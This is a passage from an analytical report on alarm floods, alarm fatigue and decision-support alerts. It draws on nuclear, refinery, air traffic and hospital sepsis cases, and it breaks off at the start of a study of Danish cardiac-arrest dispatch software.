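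Other remedies force people to reflect, for example by making them say why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the interventions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such interventions all failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. It also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A quicker way to check the answer may therefore help hurried people more than an instruction to think harder. Exploring hypotheses without a recommendation added about 20 seconds per decision in Benk and Miller's experiment, which is twice the pathologists'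 entire time limit.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes not showing the advice, and instead combining independent judgements from the person and the AI. A laboratory could average the pathologist's estimate with the AI's and ask for a second opinion whenever the two were far apart. The pathologist would spend no time on the advice, and it couldn't influence them. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment already gave the two estimates roughly equal weight, so the average might not differ much from their final answers. But if the pathologist and the AI both estimated 30% for a sample that was really 20%, the laboratory would still send it for sequencing.

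## Control rooms: alarm floods and alarms graded by priority or likelihood

The countdown limited the pathologists' time on each image, but they saw the next image only after they had answered. Alarms in a control room arrive whether or not the operator has dealt with the last one. A single fault in a power station or refinery can set off hundreds within minutes, because it disturbs the temperatures, pressures and flows of everything connected to it. Engineers call this an *alarm flood*. The operators have to work out what started it while alarms keep arriving.

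### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor's cooling water could no longer shed its heat, so its temperature and pressure rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and eight seconds into the accident the reactor shut down automatically. Five seconds later the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. Cooling water drained out through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and about half of the reactor core melted.

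More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission on the accident found that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Craig Faust, one of the two operators in the room when the accident began, later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave the operators no useful information.

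The alarms indicated symptoms but not their cause. No instrument showed how much water covered the core. A light on the panel showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the relief valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

Water in the reactor was turning to steam and pushing the remaining water into the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. The operators judged the amount of water in the reactor from the level in this tank, so when the level rose, they came to believe the reactor had too much. They had been trained never to let the whole system fill up, because the pressure would then be hard to control. When emergency pumps began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute, the operators therefore cut the flow to less than 100. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators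 had left the pumps running.

Several signs pointed to a leak, but each had another explanation that seemed reasonable on its own.

| Sign | How the operators took it | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| Pressuriser level rising | Too much water | Steam was displacing water from the reactor |
| Drain pipe below the valve hot | A known small leak, and leftover heat | The valve was still open |
| Water collecting under the reactor | Water from an unknown source | Coolant was escaping |
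| Coolant pumps shaking | The pumps might break | They were pumping steam as well as water |

The drain pipe shows how a long-standing nuisance reading can ruin good evidence. An emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But one of the valves had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, had seen readings of about 198°F, and some just over 200°F, in ordinary operation. He recalled a reading of around 230°F during the accident, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F.

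Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator thinks there is a 5% chance that a valve is stuck open before checking the pipe temperature. At a plant with no leak, a reading above 200°F might be 20 times as likely with the valve open as with it closed, which would raise the probability to 51%. At a plant where the pipe is always near 200°F, the same reading might be only twice as likely, which would raise it to about 10%. An operator at the second plant would be reasonable to give the reading little weight. The mistake was to run the plant for so long with a leak that made the reading nearly worthless. Displaying the actual temperature beside its usual value would have helped, since 285°F was far outside the normal range.

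Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had already made a similar mistake in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and they interfered with the emergency pumps while the pressuriser level rose. They closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9% power, so the incident had no serious consequences. The manufacturer and the regulator investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

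At Three Mile Island, someone closed the backup valve at 6:22 a.m. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

### Milford Haven

An explosion at an oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994 also involved a control valve that was shut when the control system indicated it was open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The screens gave no overview of the process, and too many alarms made the operators less effective. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

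The usual figure is 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or 25 a minute. An operator who needs ten seconds for each alarm can handle six a minute. After 11 minutes, that operator would have dealt with 66 alarms and have 209 waiting, which would take another 35 minutes to clear. Two operators who divided the work perfectly would get through 132, less than half. If one alarm was essential to understanding the problem, a single operator who picked alarms at random would have a 24% chance of reaching it before the explosion.

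Ten seconds is barely enough to read and acknowledge an alarm. Diagnosing a fault takes much longer, so the real capacity was probably lower.

Floods on this scale became common partly because alarms became easy to add. In older control rooms, each alarm needed its own wiring and a space on a wall panel, and engineers sometimes had to remove one to add another. Digital control systems let engineers add an alarm by typing in a value. Some installers set alarms at 20% and 80% of every instrument's range out of habit, and companies often responded to an operating mistake by adding another alarm. Nobody was responsible for how many alarms would go off together, though each addition might have looked sensible.

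### Limits on alarm rates

Two documents now guide most work on this problem. A British association of industrial equipment users first published the guide EEMUA 191 in 1999, and the International Society of Automation published the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009. Both treat the operator's attention as limited and set targets for how much of it an alarm system may take up.

| Measure | Target for each operator |
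|---|---|
| Average rate in normal operation | About one alarm every ten minutes, and no more than two |
| First ten minutes after a major upset | Under 10 alarms is manageable, over 100 is excessive |
| Start of a flood | More than 10 alarms in ten minutes |
| End of a flood | Fewer than 5 alarms in ten minutes |
| Mix of priorities | About 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low |

The Milford Haven operators were receiving 25 alarms a minute, or 250 every ten minutes, which is 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins.

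A better mix of priorities would have helped even with the same number of alarms. If the 275 alarms had followed the recommended proportions, about 14 would have been high priority and 41 medium. One operator could have handled those 55 at ten seconds each and ignored the rest. But if each high-priority alarm needed a minute of thought, those 14 alone would have taken 14 minutes, three more than the operators had. The recommended proportions also apply to the alarms engineers configure, not the ones that sound in an emergency, which may include an unusually large share of serious alarms.

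Designers can also suppress alarms that follow from another alarm. If a pump stops, a low-flow alarm further down the same pipe usually adds no information. But suppression is safe only if the software is right about the cause. At Three Mile Island, software that inferred from the panel light that the valve had closed might have classed the drain-pipe temperature as leftover heat and hidden it, removing evidence against the operators' mistaken belief. Vista treats a broken sensor as one more possible fault, which offers some protection against this, provided the designers have included the right sensor.

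An alarm system can also meet all of these targets when most of its alarms are false, because the targets only limit the number of alarms. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) concerns a system in West African airspace that recorded 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months, which is slightly less than one a day and far from a flood. But the study warns that if false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as other alarms, controllers may start to disregard the other alarms too.

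### Priority and probability

Engineers usually set an alarm's priority in advance, based on how bad the consequences would be if nobody responded to a real alarm and how soon they would follow. This priority doesn't measure how likely the alarm is to be real, which may change from minute to minute as other readings come in. An operator who takes "high priority" to mean "probably true" can therefore be badly misled.

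Suppose three alarms go off together, with the following invented values.

| Alarm | Harm if real | Time left | Chance it is real | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpressure in a reaction vessel | 1,000 | 3 minutes | 2% | 20 |
| Leaking pump seal | 100 | 30 minutes | 60% | 60 |
| High level in a storage tank | 10 | 2 hours | 95% | 9.5 |

Sorting by priority puts the vessel first and the tank last, while sorting by likelihood reverses that order. Sorting by expected harm puts the pump first. If each check takes two minutes and the operator can prevent the harm by finishing the check in time, the best order is the vessel, then the pump, then the tank. Starting with the pump would leave only one minute to check the vessel.

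If the pump seal also had only three minutes left, however, the operator could check just one of them. The pump would be the better choice because checking it would prevent 60 points of expected harm, compared with 20 for the vessel. A list sorted by priority would still put the vessel first, because its possible harm is ten times as great. Vista's separate lists for probability and expected harm avoided part of this problem.

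Priorities have the practical advantage that engineers can discuss them calmly before anything goes wrong. Software must estimate likelihood during the emergency by combining several readings, and its estimates may be least accurate in rare situations with little data.

### Alarms that say how likely they are

An ordinary alarm has one threshold and is either silent or sounding. Designers tend to set the threshold low so that the alarm misses very little, which produces many false alarms. A *likelihood alarm* adds a second, higher threshold. It warns that something may be wrong when the evidence falls between the two thresholds, and sounds a full alarm when the evidence exceeds the higher one. The number of alerts stays the same, but the operator can tell which are more likely to be real.

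Grading alerts by likelihood gives operators more information, which can reduce their mistakes even if the detector gets no better at spotting faults. Suppose a detector gives 68 alerts, of which 27 are real, and that acting on a false alert is as bad as ignoring a real one. If all the alerts look alike, the best policy is to ignore them all and make 27 mistakes, since acting on every one would mean 41. Now suppose the same detector labels 16 of the alerts as alarms, of which 14 are real, and the other 52 as warnings, of which 13 are real. An operator who acts only on the alarms makes 15 mistakes: two needless responses and 13 missed events.

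Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms in 1988. Participants did a continuous tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers contained a signal. The alarm used colours or a synthetic voice to indicate how likely a signal was. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) note in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that likelihood alarms beat ordinary ones only when the workload was high, and that the experiment had just four participants.

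In Wiczorek and Manzey's own experiment, 60 participants did two jobs at once in a simulated chemical plant. They calculated and placed orders for chemicals, with 15 seconds for each order, and they did quality control on containers. Every eight seconds the software assessed a container, and the participant could request a repair. Half of the participants had an ordinary alarm, with a green light for a good container and a red one for a suspected fault. The others also had an amber light for a possible fault. Participants earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 for each wrong decision about a container.

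Both systems gave 68 alerts over 100 containers. The graded system showed 16 as red alarms, 14 of them true, and 52 as amber warnings, while the ordinary system showed all 68 in red. Half of the participants in each group could click to see the raw data, a picture that showed conclusively whether the container was faulty.

| | Ordinary alarm | Graded: red alarm | Graded: amber warning |
|---|---|---|---|
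| No raw data: repaired | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Raw data available: repaired without checking | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Raw data available: checked first | 92% | 37% | 92% |

When they had no access to the raw data, people with graded alarms made fewer wrong decisions about containers than people with ordinary alarms. They complied with nearly all the red alarms, whereas people with ordinary alarms ignored about a third of theirs. Responding less after many false alarms is often called the *cry-wolf effect*. Wiczorek and Manzey point out that grading moved the effect to the amber warnings but did not eliminate it. In the worked example, where 13 of the 52 warnings are real, a person who responded to a random 31% of them would miss about nine real ones.

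When people could see the raw data, both groups made few wrong decisions, and the difference between them disappeared. People with graded alarms checked somewhat less often, about 54 times per 100 containers compared with 63 for people with ordinary alarms, calculated from the percentages in the table. They also placed more correct orders, whether or not they could see the raw data.

Wiczorek and Manzey conclude that the option to check reduced the number of orders only for people with ordinary alarms. That conclusion is weak, because their test of whether checking affected the two groups differently was far from significant. There is better support for their finding that graded alarms left people more time for their other job overall.

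Checking was also unusually easy in this experiment, because participants only had to count the marks in a picture to see whether there were 15 or 16. In a refinery, an operator may have to send someone to look at a valve and may still be unsure afterwards. Wiczorek and Manzey describe a 2008 experiment by Bustamante in which the extra information still left at least 12% uncertainty, and people with graded alarms gained nothing from it.

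### When grading added nothing

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports less encouraging results from student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, which stood in for flying, while watching a small traffic display. A new aircraft appeared on the display every ten seconds, and the pilots had to click on any that would come within three miles of their own. An alert helped them but was right only about 75% of the time. Twelve pilots took part in each of two experiments, and each pilot used both an ordinary alert and a graded one with a middle level for doubtful cases.

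The graded alert had no general benefit in either experiment. In the first, it increased the pilots' tracking error by about 7%. It sped up their responses to conflicts when tracking was easy but slowed them when tracking was hard. In the second, it made pilots doing the harder tracking task worse at telling conflicts from safe passes.

The counts of true and false alerts suggest why. The table gives the share of each kind of alert that signalled a real conflict.

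| | Ordinary alert | Graded: top level | Graded: middle level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 78% | 81% | 48% |
| Second experiment | 72% | 71% | 50% |

The top level was hardly more reliable than the ordinary alert, and slightly less reliable in the second experiment. The middle level was right about half the time, so pilots could neither ignore it nor act on it without looking. They therefore had to examine the display after almost every alert, as they did with the ordinary one, and also remember what two signals meant. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, by contrast, the red alarm was right 88% of the time, which gave people a good reason to act on it at once.

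Wiczorek and Manzey offer a different explanation. They doubt that the middle level in the pilots' display, an amber border around the screen, was really a likelihood alarm, because it marked aircraft that would pass three or four miles away. A pilot could reasonably have read it as indicating distance or the seriousness of the threat. That would be the same confusion between likelihood and priority as in a refinery. Either explanation, or both, could account for the results, and with only 12 pilots in each experiment, chance could have hidden a modest benefit.

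### Missed events and false alarms

Wickens and Colcombe also asked whether misses or false alarms change people's behaviour more. In the first experiment, the ordinary alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms in each session of 80 aircraft. For the second, they lowered the threshold, so it missed 4 conflicts and gave 16 false alarms.

More false alarms should lower pilots' compliance when the alert sounds, and fewer misses should raise their reliance on it when it is silent, which would leave more attention for flying. The results supported the prediction about reliance. Average tracking error was about 11% lower in the second experiment. Wickens and Colcombe attribute this to pilots spending less time watching a silent display.

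The evidence on compliance is much less clear. Pilots took longer to respond in the second experiment only under some conditions, such as easy tracking. An analysis of response times suggested that both compliance and reliance had gone up with the ordinary alert. This isn't very surprising, because the share of true alerts had fallen only from 78% to 72%. Such a small change can't show what happens when 5% of alarms are real.

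The pilots in the second experiment were also far better at identifying conflicts. Their sensitivity (d') was 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first experiment, although the alert's own sensitivity had barely improved. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain this. The two experiments used different pilots, so part of the gap may be due to differences between the pilots rather than the threshold.

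Colcombe's dissertation reports four related experiments in which more false alarms made people worse at tracking and at a memory task, the opposite of the result for tracking in the 2007 paper. The results may disagree because a lower alarm threshold helps with the other task by letting people stop watching a silent display, but hurts it by interrupting them more often. Which effect is larger probably depends on how long each interruption lasts and how much the operator was watching the display before. Grading the alerts didn't remove the harm in Colcombe's experiments either.

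### Air traffic controllers and the cry-wolf effect

Air traffic controllers have software that warns them when two aircraft may come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar records of 497 such alerts from five facilities to look for a cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts make controllers complacent about true ones. Of the alerts, 47% were false. Wickens and colleagues found that facilities with more false alerts did not have more slow or missing responses to true ones, or more aircraft that came too close.

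The records showed that controllers often acted before the alert went off. They were already watching the aircraft on radar, so their response to a conflict didn't depend much on whether they trusted the software. The result is therefore hard to apply to people who depend on alarms to learn that anything has happened, such as the operators at Three Mile Island, who could not look at the reactor instead if they stopped paying attention to the alarm panel.

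A comparison of five facilities can also miss a real effect. The facilities with the most false alerts may have had the heaviest traffic and therefore the most practised controllers, whose skill could have offset any loss of attention. A stronger test would follow the same controllers before and after a change in the rate of false alerts.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the US aviation regulator by Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), presents similar facts as a greater cause for concern. It examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings from 22 facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts at en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 44% at facilities nearer airports. When they did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. Allendoerfer and colleagues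 estimate that 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts were a nuisance, meaning they were valid under the software's rules but gave the controller no useful information.

That estimate is compatible with the 47% that Wickens and colleagues classed as false. An alert can correctly predict that two aircraft will come too close and still be a nuisance if the controller has already told one of them to turn. Improving the software's predictions of flight paths would reduce false alerts, but would do less to reduce alerts that arrive after the controller has dealt with the problem. To prevent those, the software would need access to the controller's instructions.

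None of the alerts that controllers left unanswered led to a formal operational error, which suggests that ignoring them was usually reasonable but doesn't show that it was safe enough. At least 267 conflict alerts received no response. If those were a random sample of unanswered alerts, the true error rate could still be about 1 in 90. A system that produces thousands of alerts could then have dozens of errors, even though a study of this size found none.

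Allendoerfer and colleagues warn that so many nuisance alerts may dull controllers' responses to real ones, although their study did not measure such a decline. They recommend making alerts more noticeable as a conflict gets closer and letting controllers silence the alert for a conflict they have dealt with. The software would keep checking the situation and sound the alert again if it met further danger criteria.

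## Hospital wards: false alarms, alarm fatigue and sepsis alerts

A nurse is often in another room when a patient's monitor sounds and may have to walk over to check whether anything is wrong, whereas air traffic controllers who leave an alert unanswered are usually already watching the aircraft. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) describe a widely reported death in an American hospital in 2010. The patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

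### Counting the alarms

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days in March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced about 2.56 million alarms. Most were silent on-screen messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. Spending a minute checking each one would take about a quarter of the shift.

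Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient set off 45% of these alarms, which could have skewed the figure, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

The share of false alarms varied a lot by type. About 32% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal quivering of the heart, were false, compared with 67% for a stopped heart and 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. Many true alarms needed no treatment either. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 502 were true, and 334 of those came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, so roughly one in 300 ventricular tachycardia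 alarms marked an emergency.

The causes were often mundane. Toothbrushing can produce a signal that looks like a lethal heart rhythm. The monitors recorded seven views of the heart's electrical activity but showed only two at the bedside, and sometimes the only clean view was not among them. A false alarm could then look real to a nurse who checked the screen. One patient had a heart rate of 130 to 135 and an alarm limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

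Recent figures are also high. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish hospitals. About 85% were technical alarms, caused for example by a loose sensor. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) reports that 72% to 99% of alarms needed no action in older studies, and up to 94% in newer reviews.

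An alarm can be accurate and still need no action. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) counted accurate alarms and alarms that needed action separately at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. In intensive care, 76% of alarms about a patient's condition were accurate, but only 13% needed action. On an ordinary ward, the figures were 39% and 1%. Better sensors would remove many of the ward's false alarms, but would help less in intensive care, where most alarms were already accurate. To reduce accurate alarms that need no action, the hospital would have to change its criteria for triggering an alarm.

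### Three explanations of alarm fatigue

Nurses may respond slowly to alarms because repetition wears down their attention, as the word "fatigue" suggests, because they have learned that the alarms seldom matter, or because they have too much else to do. These explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions and require different remedies.

| Explanation | When responses should slow | What should help |
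|---|---|---|
| Repetition dulls attention | After many exposures to the same alarm, even if it is usually right | New sounds, or breaks from the alarm |
| A reasonable response to alarms that are rarely right | For patients and alarm types with a poor record, but not for those with a good one | More accurate and more relevant alarms |
| Overload | When there is too much to do, with less urgent alarms suffering first | More staff, or less work of any kind |

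So few alarms are useful that the second explanation is plausible even without measuring nurses' response times. On the Philadelphia ward, someone who went to every alarm would have made about 99 unnecessary trips for each useful one.

### Timing the nurses

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours. They timed how long a nurse took to reach or look in on a patient after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. They compared these times with the number of needless alarms for the same patient in the previous two hours.

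| Needless alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

The typical response became much slower in intensive care. On the ward it hardly changed, but the slowest responses became slower, and some took over an hour. The bottom row is based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, probably from a handful of patients, and the increase in response time from the middle row to the bottom one was not statistically significant.

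All three explanations predict this pattern. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 needless alarms in two hours hears alarms repeatedly, has good reason to expect the next one to be false, and may also be busy caring for that child. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. It does show that responses are slower where needless alarms are common, which researchers had previously mostly assumed.

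A larger study by the same team better separates the explanations. The team filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), nurses took 5.5 minutes to respond if an earlier alarm from the same patient had needed action, and 10.7 minutes otherwise. They took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. If repetition alone dulled attention, an earlier alarm should have slowed the next response whether or not it had needed action. Nurses seem instead to have kept track of which patients' alarms were worth answering.

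CHOP Research Institute's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the hospital's own summary, adds results that suggest different explanations. Nurses with only one patient responded faster, as the overload explanation predicts. Responses slowed a little with every hour of a shift, which fits either repeated exposure to alarms or ordinary tiredness. Nurses with less than a year's experience were also faster, perhaps because alarms had not yet dulled their attention or because they had not yet learned how seldom alarms matter. Nurses also responded faster when no family member was with the child. Waiting is less risky when a parent is there to call for help.

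Nurses reached the alarms that did need action in under a minute on average. Christopher Bonafide, who led the study, takes this as a sign that nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. In signal detection terms, that would be high sensitivity with a strict criterion. But this reasoning could be circular. If a child's oxygen level drops and recovers before a slow nurse arrives, there is nothing left to treat, and reviewers may class the alarm as needless. In the 2015 study, the team tried to prevent this by also counting alarms that should have led to action but didn't, though reviewers can't always identify those from video.

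Staff in the Swedish emergency departments normally confirmed level 1 alarms in 11 seconds and level 2 alarms in 132 seconds. When there were 100 more alarms in an hour, confirmation took less than one second longer for level 1 and about 21 seconds longer for level 2. Staff under pressure apparently kept responding quickly to the alarms they considered most urgent and let the others wait.

### Repeated reminders on a screen

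Electronic reminders are easier to study than bedside alarms because the software logs every response. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. These went to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in New York over three and a half years.

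To test whether repetition dulls attention, they followed six new reminders for at least six months each, checking whether clinicians accepted them often at first and then less and less. Only a flu vaccination reminder for older patients showed that pattern, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders is a small number, and these clinicians were already getting thousands a year, so they may have become indifferent to all reminders before the new ones arrived.

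Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised trial with a different result. Doctors' response rate to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Among these studies, this is the best evidence that repetition itself makes doctors respond less, though they could also have been learning that the alerts seldom led to a suitable patient.

Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders fell 30% with each additional reminder they received per visit. At that rate, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% acts on an average of 0.60, while one who gets four accepts 14% and acts on 0.56, so the fourth reminder produces no extra care. This is what we would expect from overload if a visit has time for only so many extra tasks. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference, so acceptance depended on crowding within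 a visit rather than total workload.

Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians dismissed 88% of repeats when they had dismissed the first reminder and 52% when they had accepted it. Ancker and colleagues count repeats as a source of overload because they take effort to read and dismiss. But dismissing a repeat could equally be a reasonable response, since a patient who refused a vaccine in March will often refuse it again in June.

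These comparisons are between clinicians, whose patients and habits differ in other ways. Still, together with the timed responses, they support repetition least of the three explanations and leave substantial roles for the other two. One hospital clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said, "we don’t rely on those alerts, so there’s no fatigue involved there".

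A nurse who has learned that one child's oxygen alarm usually means a loose sensor may reasonably respond to it slowly. That judgment will be right nearly every time, but if the child does stop breathing, the nurse will arrive late and the child may die. Telling the nurse to be more vigilant is unlikely to help for long, because the next 50 false alarms will reinforce the habit.

### How a threshold turns risk scores into alerts

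While bedside monitors react to what has already happened, sepsis software is designed to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Early treatment can save lives. The software gives every patient a risk score, effectively ranking them, and sends an alert when a score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

The invented figures below are for 1,000 patients, 40 of whom will develop sepsis.

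| Alert threshold | Patients flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis | Share correct | Extra alerts per extra case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 12 | 40% | – |
| 30 | 90 | 24 | 27% | 5 |
| 15 | 250 | 34 | 14% | 16 |

Every row ranks the patients in the same order. Only the threshold changes, which alters the staff's workload. A hospital considering a lower threshold should look at the last column. At a threshold of 15, one alert in seven is correct on average, but lowering the threshold from 30 to 15 adds 160 alerts and catches only ten more cases, or one per 16 added alerts.

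### The Epic Sepsis Model and its replacement

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, an independent test on patients the developer had not used. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) reports that in this test, at the usual threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. For every 100 patients with sepsis, it would miss 67 and flag about 240 patients who did not have it.

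The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so some of its alerts only reflected the doctors' own suspicions. Such an alert counts as a success in an accuracy test but gives the doctor no new information. A doctor who took it as confirmation would be counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 health care organisations still had the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the threshold in each one at the score that caught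 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case arising within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version was better than the old one at every site. At the same 60% catch rate, only 7% to 14% of the patients the old version flagged developed sepsis. But thresholds differ so much between sites that a hospital can't safely copy another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have had far fewer alerts and missed well over 40% of its cases.

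The 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the software caught. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. These exclusions removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases are counted as missed, the software caught about 42% of the total.

The results in the last row of the table are much worse than those in the row above because the software recalculates each score every 15 minutes, so it has 96 chances a day to raise a false alert. A test that scores whole hospital stays counts any alert before sepsis begins as correct, however early. In Oregon, a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 81 hours before sepsis began. An alert that early may have identified a frail patient who was likely to get an infection, which is useful for a watch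 list but gives a doctor little reason to start treatment that night.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found the same gap in another test of the new version. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the software ranked the right one higher 86% of the time. For single scores, the figure was 62%, where chance would give 50%. The share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a few hours after each one. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence would substantially reduce the number of alerts, but the remaining alerts would be no more accurate.

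The way researchers decide who had sepsis is also a problem. Wong and colleagues counted patients who had signs of organ damage and whose doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order those, it can cause the patient to be counted as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. They think the effect was small, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version and recorded sepsis rates did not rise after the switch to the new one. The definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, and those are the patients who most need an alert.

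### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

We can't tell from a sepsis alert's accuracy how it affects deaths. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure that effect, and they call for research that does.

The strongest evidence comes from a trial of a much simpler alert in Saudi Arabia. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) set out the plan for this *stepped-wedge* trial, in which every ward began without alerts and the wards switched them on in a random order. The alert went off when a patient had two of three bedside signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure, and confusion or drowsiness. The results, published in 2024, covered 60,055 patients on 45 wards in five hospitals. After statistical adjustment, patients on wards with alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days, with a plausible range of 7% to 23%.

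Staff on those wards ordered more blood tests and more intravenous fluids soon after an alert, so the alerts did change care. However, emergency resuscitation calls, new kidney dialysis and a gut infection linked to antibiotics all became more common. A stepped-wedge trial also compares later months with earlier ones, and this one ran from 2019 to 2021, through the first waves of Covid-19. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how well the adjustment separated the effect of the alerts from everything else that changed in those hospitals.

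A smaller trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, which Tarabichi and colleagues published in 2022, used the original Epic model in the emergency department. It randomised 598 patients and sent alerts for half of them to both a doctor and a pharmacist. These patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital. So a model that did badly in external validation seems to have helped when each alert reached someone whose job was to act on it. Neither trial compared a good model with a bad one, so the results don't show that accuracy is unimportant.

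### Danish dispatchers and software that heard more cardiac arrests

When someone's heart stops at home, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from the caller's description and explain how to do chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software in Copenhagen that analysed calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passed a threshold, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen.

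Over 16 months the software processed 169,049 calls, 1,110 of which were confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
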